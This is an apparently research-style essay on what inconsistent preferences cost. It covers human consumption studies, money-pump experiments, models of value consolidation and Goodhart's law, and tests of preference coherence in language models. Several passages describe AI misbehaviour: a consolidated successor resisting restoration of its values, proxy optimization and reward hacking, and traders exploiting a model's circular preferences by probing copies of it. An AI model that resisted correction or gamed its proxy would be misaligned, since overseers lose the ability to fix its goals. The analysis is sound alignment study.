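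Mistakes are a serious possibility here too. Choi and colleagues mention miscalculation, slips in carrying out a choice, and simple rules that people adopt when a problem is too complicated. They ignored differences of a single point to allow for an unsteady hand on the mouse, but this wouldn't account for someone who misread the graph. A clearer graph would help that person without any change to their preferences.

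### Perfectly consistent and still wasteful

A subject could score 1 in this experiment and still needlessly give up money. Someone who puts every point in the left account in every round never makes conflicting choices, because they all maximize a utility function that counts only points on the left. But when he can have 50 points on the left or 100 on the right, he chooses an even chance of 50 over an even chance of 100. About 2.5% of the subjects almost always chose the same end of the line.

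To detect this, Choi and colleagues combined each subject's choices with a mirror image of them in which the two accounts were swapped. The computer was equally likely to pick either account, so a sensible subject would have no reason to care which was which, and the combined choices should be as consistent as the originals. But the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

Of the subjects in these studies, the man who fills the left account is the closest to an agent after consolidation. No trader can run a money pump on him, because he always wants more on the left. But if his original aim was to earn money, he can lose up to half of what he could have expected in a round like the one above. The inconsistent subject with 20 points on one side and 40 on the other expects 30 points from her round. She would have expected 25 if she had cared only about the expensive account.

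### Consistency and household wealth

Choi and colleagues also asked whether people who choose consistently in the experiment do better outside it. They compared each household's wealth with the score of the member who managed its money. In their main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average person and a fairly consistent one, was associated with 18% more wealth, and their main estimates ranged from 15% to 19%. Average wealth was about 164,000 euros, so 18% is about 30,000 euros.

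That is far more than the 3 euros at stake in the experiment or the $51 in the supermarket. If inconsistency had caused the difference, it would be a strong argument for becoming consistent.

Choi and colleagues tested other explanations for the association. It hardly changed when they accounted for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness, or how long people expected to live. It weakened somewhat when they added scores from a three-question test of whether people stop to check an answer that seems obvious. Each additional correct answer on that test was associated with about 12% more wealth, although the estimate was imprecise.

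Controls like these make some explanations less likely, but they can't show that consistency makes people richer, because nobody assigned the subjects their scores. People with more money may have had more practice with investments, which would help them divide points between two risky accounts in the experiment. Good teaching, good health or a quiet place to use the computer might also improve both people's scores and their wealth.

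Choi and colleagues don't claim that anyone pumped money out of the poorer households either. They regard the score as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions. If they are right, a low score is more like a symptom of poor decision-making than a cause of lower wealth, and a person who learned to pass the test without making better decisions would be no richer.

Their most concrete lead is home ownership. People with higher scores were more likely to own a home, and Dutch tax law heavily favors owners. Someone who rents because he has never heard of the tax advantage loses a good deal of money over his life for lack of information, though his preferences may be perfectly consistent. Someone who can't get a mortgage may have both consistent preferences and good information.

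We therefore can't use the household wealth figure to estimate the loss from inconsistency. At most, it suggests that whatever makes people choose inconsistently in an experiment may also cost them money outside it.

### Trading against people whose preferences conflict

Experiments with a real trader can test whether people keep losing. The subjects are usually people who show preference reversal, which means they choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down.

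For example, a student prefers a 90% chance of $10 to a 20% chance of $50. When asked what each is worth to her, she says $8 for the safe bet and $12 for the long shot. A trader who takes her at her word can do the following:

1. He sells her the long shot for $12.
2. He offers to swap it for the safe bet. She prefers the safe bet, so she agrees.
3. He buys the safe bet from her for $8.

She now has no bet and $4 less than she started with. If she agrees to the same three trades again, she loses another $4.

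Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, found that preference reversals subsided when the setting was more like a market. Other economists have found the same in many repeated markets, including some in which the experimenter ran a money pump.

If people learn, a trader can take only a limited amount from them. If the student gives in three times before she sees what is happening, she loses $12 in all, however long the trader stays. A $50 repair looked like such a good investment because the agent in that case lost the same amount every day for ten years. The more quickly an agent notices its losses, the less it would gain by removing all its conflicts in advance.

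It is less clear what the student learned. She might have decided that the long shot is worth only $7 to her. That would be a change in her preferences, and it would protect her from any trader who offers those two bets. Or she might have learned not to deal with this man. Either change would protect her only partly, but the second would leave her open to the next trader who offers the same bets in a different order. An experimenter could find out which lesson she learned by sending in a colleague with new bets.

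It's also possible that she never valued the long shot at $12. People pricing a bet may start with the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds. If she would have lowered her price as soon as she thought about it, the trader profited from a hasty answer. Either way, thinking for a minute before trading would have saved her money without making her give up anything she cares about.

### Which losses would consistency have prevented?

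Gym memberships show how difficult the sorting can be outside a laboratory. Suppose a woman pays $600 for a year's membership and goes 20 times, so each visit costs her $30. She could have paid $10 a visit and spent only $200.

The gym's accounts would fit two explanations. She may have expected to go a hundred times, at $6 a visit, and lost $400 because she overestimated how often she would go. A perfectly consistent woman with the same belief would have bought the same membership. Or she may have known that she tends to stay on the sofa, and paid in advance to pressure herself to go in the evening. Then the loss came from a conflict between her morning and evening preferences, and a compromise between them might have saved the money.

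The same problem arises with AI systems that buy and sell. The studies above all concern people, but an AI system's losses need sorting in the same way before they count as evidence about inconsistent preferences. Suppose that an AI system runs a small shop and sells a drink for $2 that it bought for $3. The loss is $1 whatever the cause, but the remedies have little in common:

| What led to the sale | Kind of loss | What would have prevented it |
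|---|---|---|
| The system thought the drink had cost $1.50 | False belief | An accurate price list |
| A customer falsely claimed a staff discount | Persuasion | Checking who the customer was |
| The customer would have paid $4, but the system took the first offer | Poor bargaining | Holding out for more |
| The system wanted stock more than $3 in the morning, and $2 more than stock in the afternoon | Possibly inconsistent preferences | One price for the whole day |

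Even the last row shows only a possible inconsistency, because drinks may be worth less to the shop in the afternoon if it is about to close for the summer. The clearest sign of inconsistency would be a series of trades in which the system knows all the prices, nobody pressures it, and it ends up with the drink it started with and less money.

An AI system is in some ways easier to test for this than a person. An experimenter can restart it from the same state, correct a single belief, and see whether it makes the same sale. If it does, the false belief didn't cause the sale. The experimenter can then remove the customer's story about the discount and try again. Choi and colleagues could only compare people with different incomes and educations, and could not account for everything that might affect wealth.

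Memory needs to be tested separately from preferences. An AI system may handle each customer in a separate conversation, with no record of the others. If it buys a drink for $3 in one conversation and sells it for $2 in the next, the conflict may disappear when it has access to both, in which case a shared ledger would be enough. If it still trades in a cycle when it has the whole history, its preferences are more likely to be the problem.

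A good score on a test like the Dutch one would be weak evidence that an AI system had no conflicts. Choi and colleagues point out that people can choose consistently by following a simple rule that may not reflect what they want. A system that always split the points equally would score 1, but it might still contradict itself when choosing between pleasing a customer and making a profit, because the test didn't include that choice.

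### From shoppers to more capable agents

The evidence suggests that inconsistency costs people little on ordinary purchases. A reasonable guess is that a typical inconsistent household loses about 1% of its food spending, though the true figure might be zero. A substantial minority may lose an eighth of their spending in the months involved. Recovering $51 over two years would not be a good reason for a shopper to care only about coffee.

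These findings are harder to apply to an agent much more capable than a shopper. The households in these data were safe partly because the supermarkets posted the same prices for everyone and weren't trying to run a money pump on any particular household. If an agent makes large trades with well-informed rivals, they might compute its worst circle in seconds, as Smeulders did, and have the means to exploit it. But the agent could run the same calculation on itself and refuse the trade that completes the circle.

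People also have long experience with groceries. The students in the trading experiments faced unfamiliar bets, but they saw the result of each trade at once and could learn from it. An agent that makes one enormous decision, or doesn't find out the result for twenty years, gets no such practice, so the small losses in these studies are weak evidence of how much it could lose.

Finally, these methods can detect a conflict only if it changes what someone buys as prices change. Suppose one member of a couple buys a carton of cigarettes every week and the other throws it away. The supermarket's records show a steady demand for cigarettes, and the household's purchases pass every test of consistency, even though it has wasted all the money it spent on cigarettes. Human-Alice and the werewolf inflict this kind of loss on each other, and a money pump index of zero would not rule it out.

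## How much of its present values an agent would lose

Researchers can use shopping records and trading experiments to estimate roughly how much inconsistency costs. Nobody has similar records of agents that gave up all their values but one, so we have to use models to estimate what they would lose. In these models an agent can lose anywhere from none to all of what it now values, depending mostly on whether more of one value makes up for less of another.

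### Ten values and one unit of resources

Suppose an agent has ten values of equal weight and one unit of resources, such as a year of its time. It can give a tenth of the unit to each value, whereas a successor with only one of those values would spend the whole unit on it. The numbers below are only illustrative, since no real agent's values are this simple.

| How the ten values combine | Spread evenly | All on one value | Retained share |
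|---|---|---|---|
| They add up, and each grows in proportion to its resources | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 1 | 100% |
| They add up, and each grows with the square root of its resources | 10 × √0.1 = 3.16 | 1 | 32% |
| They multiply | 0.1¹⁰, which is tiny but above zero | 0 | 0% |

An agent that wants to save lives in ten equally poor towns might fit the first row. If saving a life takes the same resources everywhere, the agent loses nothing by working in only one town. When an agent's values have unequal weights, the share depends on which one it keeps. The share is 50% if it keeps one with half the weight of its most important value.

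Most human values seem closer to the second row, because the first evening with friends in a month is worth more than the twentieth. The share also falls as the number of values grows, to 10% with a hundred values. But with ten equal values, diminishing returns can't push the share below a tenth. The successor does more for its one value than the original agent did for any of the ten, so all ten together can't have been worth more than ten times what the successor achieves.

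An agent would lose everything only if the things it values are worthless without one another, as in the third row. For example, a concert needs both an orchestra and a hall, however good either one is, so someone who cares about concerts would gain nothing from a successor that only built halls.

### Why the neglected values fall to their minimum

The example assumes that the successor leaves nothing at all for the other nine values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this is what we should expect when values compete for resources. They imagine a person who gives a robot an objective that omits some of what the person cares about. Their model has four parts:

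- A list of attributes describes the world, and the person's utility rises with each of them.
- A cost function also rises with each attribute, and only states that cost no more than a fixed limit are possible.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The robot's objective rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its lower bound. Suppose the objective includes work but omits friendship, and the final state still contains one evening with friends. The robot could improve its score by shortening that evening slightly and using the time for work, so the state wasn't final. The robot would do this even if it didn't dislike friendship, because friendship takes up time that it could use for work.

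Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest with 5 of each, for a total of 20. But the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. In a simulation, total utility rose at first, then leveled off and fell.

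If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each attribute it was told to maximize and none of the others. The total is 14.1, so the retained share is 71%. A system that maximized revenue alone would end with 10, a retained share of 50%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions for a much larger loss than 29% or even 50%. One condition is that for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach this level form a compact set. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. This holds, for example, if utility and resource use each add up across attributes, each unit of an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility of another unit shrinks towards zero relative to the resources it uses.

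The other condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on the level of utility we name, and when both conditions hold, the robot eventually drives utility below that level. The theorem covers any objective that omits at least one attribute, so the designers can't avoid this result by choosing more carefully which attributes to include.

### When the lower bound limits the damage

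The condition about lower bounds does a lot of the work. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates this with an agent that cares equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can fall below zero, and the possible states are those with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The agent does best with about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. If it maximizes happiness alone, it ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so it keeps 64% of that total.

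Caring only about happiness can raise or lower the agent's total, depending on where it starts. If it has 3 of each, its total falls from 6 to 4.25. If its conflicts have left it with only 2 of each, its total rises from 4 to 4.25, even though it meets Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. An agent with such a limit could still lose a great deal, so the condition leaves out cases it should cover. He proposes a replacement he calls Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, optimization eventually leaves things worse than they were.

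An agent considering consolidation can apply this test by asking whether it would give up anything so important that no possible amount of its chosen goal could make up for losing it completely. Someone who would answer yes about her friends should expect to end up worse off than she is now with her conflicting preferences, if her successor pursues its goal to the limit. The proof doesn't establish how soon this would happen.

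### Does an agent choosing its own goal fit the model?

A consolidated successor has a fixed goal that omits most of what the agent values, and everything it does draws on the same supply of time and money. If it can use an hour of music practice for work instead, the first theorem applies to music.

But the cost function assumes that reducing any attribute frees up resources, which is false when one value is a means to another. A woman who cared only about work would still need sleep, good health and colleagues willing to help her. She would keep these at whatever level produced the most work, which might be well above the minimum. She would give up any of them once she found a better means to the same end, such as a drug that replaced sleep.

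The lower bounds also differ from value to value. If she drops her interest in opera, the worst result is that she never goes again. But if she drops her concern for animals, her successor might run a factory farm because it is profitable, which is worse by her present values than doing nothing for animals. The retained share can fall below zero only when a neglected value can go below neutral in this way.

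Finally, the model assumes a single true utility function. An agent with inconsistent preferences has no such function, so the model can produce only a range of losses.

### Keeping every value but changing how they trade off

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't cover a goal that includes every value, such as a compromise among an agent's values. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies successors with such goals, which care about all the same attributes as the original agent but may trade them off differently.

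They give the example of an AI system that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. The owners trained it to care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals, so it has to choose a balance. It could serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though it cares about satisfaction and can measure it accurately.

Cross and colleagues prove that when the possible amounts of each attribute are limited, then for any Pareto-optimal outcome, however little the original agent likes it, some goal that rises with every attribute ranks that outcome highest. The successor will not waste anything, but the original agent may dislike how it divides the resources.

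A successor can care about all of an agent's values and still neglect most of them. In the ten-value example, suppose the agent's values have diminishing returns, as in the second row, but the successor counts each value in proportion to the resources spent on it and gives one of them 1% more weight than the rest. The successor then spends everything on that one, and the retained share is 32%.

A much larger mistake can do less harm. Suppose the successor gets the diminishing returns right but gives one value twice its proper weight. It will spend four times as much on that value as on each of the others, or 4/13 of the resources against 1/13. By the original weights, this is worth

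√(4/13) + 9 × √(1/13) = 3.05

which is 96% of the best possible 3.16. So for this agent, getting the shape of its values right matters much more than getting the weights right.

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that bad goals exist, not that an agent is likely to end up with one. We would need to know how the agent arrives at its goal to estimate that likelihood.

### Is value fragile?

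Yudkowsky (2009) makes the best-known argument that small changes in values lead to enormous losses. In *Value is Fragile*, he holds that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth. For example, a mind with nearly all human values but no capacity for boredom could find one excellent experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether it had really done so.

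These examples are persuasive because each missing value seems to be a condition for the others to count. A wonderful day loses much of its worth if it is repeated a billion times. Values that multiply work in roughly this way. A successor that omits one of the ten values and divides its resources equally among the other nine retains nothing if the values multiply, but 95% if the total is the sum of the square roots of the resources given to each value. Yudkowsky claims that more than one of the possible omissions would be fatal, not that all of them would.

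Quintin Pope denies that small differences have such large effects. In his view, a person or an AI has a range of values that come into play in different situations, rather than a precise set of true values that a successor must match exactly. A successor whose values only partly overlap with these is therefore still worth something.

Suppose the successor gives 90% of its resources to one value and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other nine. If total value is the sum of the square roots of the resources each value receives, this raises the retained share from 32% to 60%. If total value is the product of those resources, the retained share is still less than a hundred-thousandth of one percent. Partial overlap therefore helps very little unless gains in one value can make up for losses in others.

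One objection to Pope is that values differ in many respects, so an overlap that looks large in a simple diagram may actually be tiny. If two ranges overlap by 90% in each of ten independent respects, they share about 35% of their total volume. With a hundred respects, they share less than 0.003%. Pope accepted that this makes overlap harder, but thought it would still be easier than matching a set of exact points. The calculation also assumes that a difference in one respect can't be made up in another, which is part of the dispute between the two sides.

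Neither Yudkowsky nor Pope measures how human values combine. Everyday choices partly support both views. People often accept fewer evenings with friends for a better job, so within the usual range, more of one value can make up for less of another. But few would accept any salary in exchange for never having another friend. If values add up near the middle of the range and multiply near the ends, Pope is right about a successor with slightly different priorities, and Yudkowsky is right about one that drops something essential.

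An agent that adopts a single goal gives up all but one of its values completely, so Pope's argument gives it little reason for reassurance. The goal might overlap with a tenth of what the agent cares about, and if any two of its values are worthless without each other, the agent loses the benefit of both by keeping only one.

### Mistakes about one's own values

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what it values, but people often don't. Someone might sell his workshop to spend his retirement sailing, then find that he misses the workshop more than he enjoys the boat.

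An agent that optimizes strongly can turn a small mistake about its values into a disaster. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI system that sets two switches at a railway junction where two trains are approaching. The operators value the four possible results on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system's values match theirs except in one case:

| Result | Value to the operators | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
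| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

Setting the switches at random would cause a crash a quarter of the time, but this system causes one every time because it looks for the result with the highest score, and the only error is in that score.

Some errors are less dangerous than this. Suppose an agent scores thousands of plans and never misjudges one by more than 1 point. The plan with the highest score is then at most 2 points worse than the best plan. But if the agent overrates a single worthless plan by 50 points, it may well choose that one. The more plans it considers, the more likely it is to come across such a plan.

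Several recent works study this difference mathematically. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It finds that the effect of optimization depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme amounts of real value. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimization goes from useful to useless and then to harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow the errors to be related to the goal. When extreme values of both the errors and the goal are rare, this doesn't change the kind of result, but they give an example with frequent extreme errors in which too much optimization does harm.

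A description of values also has to contain enough detail. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a very capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An agent describing its own values has an advantage over these designers because it has more direct access to the values it is describing. But it gives up this advantage if it consolidates its values into a single goal. "Get as many apples as possible" is easy to write down because it contains almost no information about anything else the agent cares about.

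### What a mistake costs when nobody can correct it

The chance of a mistake lowers the retained share that an agent should expect. If p is the probability of a mistake, the expected share is

(1 − p) × share if right + p × share if wrong

Suppose the agent keeps one of its ten values, as in the second row, and would retain 32% if it has understood that value correctly. It thinks there is a 20% chance that it has misunderstood the value, in which case its successor would produce nothing it cares about. The expected retained share is 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 0, or about 26%. If pursuing the mistaken goal would cause harm, with a retained share of −50%, the expected share falls to about 16%.

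A description that tries to include everything can also go wrong. Suppose the agent writes down all ten of its values and has a 5% chance of forgetting each one. The chance that it remembers them all is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the values multiply, forgetting even one reduces the total to zero, so the expected share is also about 60%. If they add up with square roots, the expected share is about 97%.

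If the agent could correct its mistake, it would lose much less. Suppose the agent with a 20% chance of keeping the wrong value would notice the mistake after using a tenth of its resources and then switch to the right one. If its resources arrive steadily and each period counts separately, it would retain 90% of 32% even after a mistake, which would raise its expected share from 26% to about 31%.

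The retired man can buy another workshop because he still misses the old one. After consolidation, however, the agent no longer has the values it would need to recognize its mistake. Yudkowsky argues that lost values wouldn't return, since nothing would be left that wanted to bring them back. The successor would also have a reason to prevent anyone else from restoring them, as Omohundro's chess robot would resist learning to care about checkers.

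When a system optimizes an imperfect measure more and more intensely, the true benefit may rise at first and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under quite general conditions there is at most one such turning point. An agent that still had its old values could watch for the turning point and stop there, but a successor that cares only about the measure would have no reason to stop.

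Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a more ambitious remedy: the person regularly revises the robot's objective to include the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they require. The person gains at every step if the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too much between revisions. Neth objects that the person would have to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and someone who could do that would hardly need a simplified objective. He suggests the more modest approach of stopping the robot whenever things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better objective.

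Both remedies need someone who still has the original values and the power to intervene. An agent could try to arrange this by adopting a single goal for a month, with an automatic return to its old values at the end. Its successor would have to be unable to cancel the return. The agent would avoid the permanent loss because this would be a temporary experiment, and it wouldn't really have consolidated.

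An agent that stays open to correction may revise its values for bad reasons as well as good ones. An arsonist could persuade Omohundro's book lover to enjoy burning books, for example, and a fixed goal would have prevented this. An agent benefits from staying open only if it is better at correcting its mistakes than others are at persuading it to make new ones.

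## How the losses change with power, competitors and time

An agent's power, its competitors and how long it expects to last all affect what it loses through conflicting preferences and what it would lose by adopting a single goal. A shopper with circular preferences might lose a few dollars a month, while an agent with the same preferences running a national economy could waste billions.

### Fewer exploiters, but more to waste

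Power tends to reduce the part of the inconsistency loss that goes to exploiters, because as an agent gets richer, fewer traders have anything it wants and doesn't already control. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes the extreme case, in which an AI is so much more powerful than everyone else that it needn't worry about how they treat it. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) suggests that a less powerful AI living among humans might need immunity only to the kinds of exploitation that humans can manage.

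Power doesn't reduce the waste from internal conflict. In the Tullock contest, two equal parts of an agent use up half of whatever they fight over. Human-Alice and the werewolf would waste $50 fighting over $100, and $50 million fighting over $100 million.

Power also raises the consolidation loss. If a weak agent stops caring about music, others will still make music. By its old values, which favor music no matter who makes it, little is lost. But if the agent controls everything, nobody can make up for what it neglects.

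To see how large this effect could be, suppose the world has 100 units of resources and the agent has ten equal values. Each value grows with the square root of the resources that anyone spends on it, and other people divide their resources evenly among the ten. The agent can do the same, or its consolidated successor can spend everything it has on one value. The retained share counts only what the agent's own resources add:

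| Share of the world's resources the agent controls | Retained share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 100% | 32% |

The values and the successor's goal are the same in every row. A person who devotes her life to one cause can therefore do nearly as much good by her old standards as before, but an agent that runs the world and devotes itself to one cause loses two thirds of what it could have had. The loss would be smaller if other people noticed what the agent was neglecting and spent more on it.

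### When others can read an agent's preferences

A powerful AI may be easier to study than a person. Anyone who gets hold of its code can test trades on a copy, restarting it so that it remembers nothing, until they find a circle of trades it will accept. They can then offer those trades to the original. The students in the trading experiments could learn from their losses, but the original AI would have no losses to learn from until the trader already knew what to offer.

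If one copy of an agent has circular preferences, all the other copies have them too. A trader who can take $3 from each of a million copies makes $3 million, even if every copy catches on after one round.

An AI can reveal its preferences even if its code is secret. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent's actions show what it wants unless it acts at random or gives something up to mislead observers. Different AI systems may also have similar preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) compared the preferences of 20 language models from ten providers over types of question in *AI Revealed Preferences*, and found that the correlation between two models was typically about 0.79. A trader who finds a circle in one model's preferences might therefore try the same trades on the others, although models with similar rankings don't necessarily make similar mistakes.

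The code's owner can run the same search, so readable code raises the loss from inconsistency mainly when outsiders search harder than the owner.

### Are more capable models more consistent?

If greater ability removed the conflicts among an agent's preferences, a powerful agent would lose little to them. Several groups have tested whether more capable language models have fewer such conflicts, with mixed results.

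In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then estimated how often a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were circular. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1% in the largest.

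A model that answered at random would form circles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers to three questions are circles. Such a model might be indifferent between the options and have no conflicting preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models answered more decisively, so some of the fall in circles may come from firmer preferences rather than from fewer conflicts among firm preferences.

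Even a low rate of stable circles can give a trader many to exploit. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million sets of three, so if 1% of them were stable circles, a trader could choose from over 200,000.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the result holds when a model has to act on its choice. They had 20 models choose between two tasks, such as two questions to answer, and then do the one they picked. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences and stronger preferences overall. Choices that a model has to act on are better evidence than stated opinions, though nobody knows whether a model loses anything by doing a task it likes less.

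A single ranking also predicts most of what models choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that rankings fitted to some of the choices made by seven models predicted 94% of their other choices, on subjects including religion, animals and government policy.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices. They took statements from Mazeika's list and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each. For example, if a statement says a town allows peaceful protests, a weaker version might require a permit, and a stronger one might also protect protesters from being fired. A model that prefers the original to some unrelated outcome should prefer the stronger version to that outcome too.

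Ajayi and colleagues made 100 series of seven progressively better versions of a statement and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. Each test paired one series with one alternative, and a model passed if it chose the statement at least as often each time the statement improved. On average, models passed only 59.5% of these tests. Yet when they compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. A model could therefore have circular preferences like the diner's, preferring a better version to a worse one, the worse one to an alternative, and the alternative to the better version.

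The test is harsh because a single small dip is enough to fail. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of going the wrong way, only about 61% of series would pass. But not all the failures came from near-indifference between the options, since the models usually made the same choice almost every time they faced a given pair.

Size didn't reliably help. The table shows how often the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed, with and without time to reason before answering:

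| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the middle-sized model did best in both columns. GLM-4.5, a model from another developer, did worse with reasoning, passing 70.7% of the time compared with 79.5% without it.

These results don't have to contradict Mazeika's. Three outcomes picked at random, such as a kayak, an asteroid strike and a fall in poverty, are usually so different that they are easy to rank consistently. The versions in a series differ only slightly, which makes them harder to rank. More capable models may no longer have the crude conflicts but still have many of the subtle ones. A determined trader could still exploit those, though each circle of trades would probably earn less.

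### The same ranking, but different prices

An agent can rank everything consistently and still be open to a money pump if its prices conflict. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wants. They then asked how much the person would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel room, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

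Suppose a model says that the person would pay $400 for a direct flight and $300 for one with a stopover. Asked to compare them at equal prices, it says that the direct flight is worth $60 more. Both answers rank the direct flight first, so there is no circle in the ranking. But if a shopping program acts on these prices, a dealer can do the following:

1. He gives the program the stopover flight and $60 in exchange for its direct flight.
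2. He buys the stopover flight from it for $300.
3. He sells it the direct flight for $400.

The program has its original flight and $40 less. Ford and colleagues found large, persistent conflicts between the two kinds of answer, which no single set of dollar values could explain. Here the customer would bear the loss, since the models were estimating someone else's preferences.

Their test assumes that how much an item is worth to someone doesn't depend on how much money they have left. That seems reasonable for a hotel room but less so for an apartment that takes up half of someone's income.

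### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

"Incoherent" has another meaning in *The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026). They gave models tasks with known correct answers, usually at least 30 times each, and divided the errors into two parts. Bias is the error a model makes consistently, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the error that changes from one attempt to the next. They define error-incoherence as

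variance / (bias² + variance)

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error due to variance, so it can rise while the model's behavior becomes more reliable. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a large one has a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 15, error-incoherence is 40% for the small model and 60% for the large one, even though the large model's variance is less than half as large.

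Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family of models, it fell with model size on easy questions and tended to rise with size on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. They also trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, they came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

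The hypothesis that intelligence brings incoherence is older than the paper. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, asked one group of people to rank AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by incoherence. The more intelligent the first group considered something, the more incoherent the second group tended to consider it. The survey recorded people's impressions of an earlier generation of AI, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

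Error-incoherence is a poor measure of inconsistent preferences. The diner who accepts every trade in the same order every night loses a penny each time, yet his behavior has no variance. A shopper with consistent preferences who sometimes presses the wrong button does behave variably, and her errors, measured against what she meant to order, could be entirely incoherent in Hägele's sense.

The remedies differ as well. Averaging several independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers, so averaging five would cut the large model's variance from 15 to 3. Averaging would not help the diner, who makes the same mistake every time. It is also hard to use for actions that can't be undone, such as selling a house, because the agent can't repeat them and average the results.

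The five studies of consistency compare as follows:

| Study | What counts as inconsistent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Three stated preferences that form a circle | Rarer in more capable models |
| Wang and colleagues | Three choices between tasks that form a circle | Rarer in more capable models |
| Ajayi and colleagues | A better version of an outcome does worse against the same alternative | Common, with no clear improvement with size |
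| Ford and colleagues | Dollar values that no single utility function fits | Large conflicts in tests on six models |
| Hägele and colleagues | The share of error due to variance | Falls with size on easy questions, but not on the hardest |

None of them measured how much a model lost. The best-supported conclusion is that more capable models have fewer obvious circles in their preferences, which should lower the share of resources they waste. Whether the total also falls depends on how fast their resources grow. If an agent halves the share it wastes while its resources increase tenfold, it wastes five times as much as before.

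### How quickly competition removes mistakes

Competitors might eliminate agents that waste resources, even if those agents never fix their inconsistent preferences. Economists call this argument "market selection" when they apply it to investors.

Suppose Nora and Sam start with $100 each and bet on a series of coin tosses. The coin is fair, as Nora knows, but Sam thinks it has a 60% chance of landing heads. On each toss, they both bet all their money, divided between heads and tails in proportion to how likely they think each is. An investor who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth would do the same. They then share the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side.

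Nora puts $50 on each side, while Sam puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails. If the coin lands heads, Sam gets 60/110 of the $200 pot, or about $109. If it lands tails, he gets 40/90, or about $89. Each heads multiplies the ratio of his wealth to hers by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One heads and one tails together multiply it by 0.96, so Sam's share of the money gradually shrinks. Critch and Russell's robot uses the same rule to shift its weights between Bob and his friend.

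The speed depends heavily on the size of the mistake. If heads and tails come up equally often, the ratio halves after about 34 tosses. If Sam instead believed the chance of heads was 51%, the ratio would take nearly 3,500 tosses to halve. An error one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long to have the same effect. With one bet a year, competition could take millennia to make much difference to an investor who is only slightly wrong.

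Sam's problem is a false belief. His preferences are consistent, so nobody could run a money pump on him. The diner might know all about coins and do as well as Nora while paying pennies to swap pizzas every evening. Market selection of this kind therefore shows more about what happens to mistaken investors than to inconsistent ones. An inconsistent agent loses ground only if its conflicts affect how it invests or waste money it would otherwise have invested.

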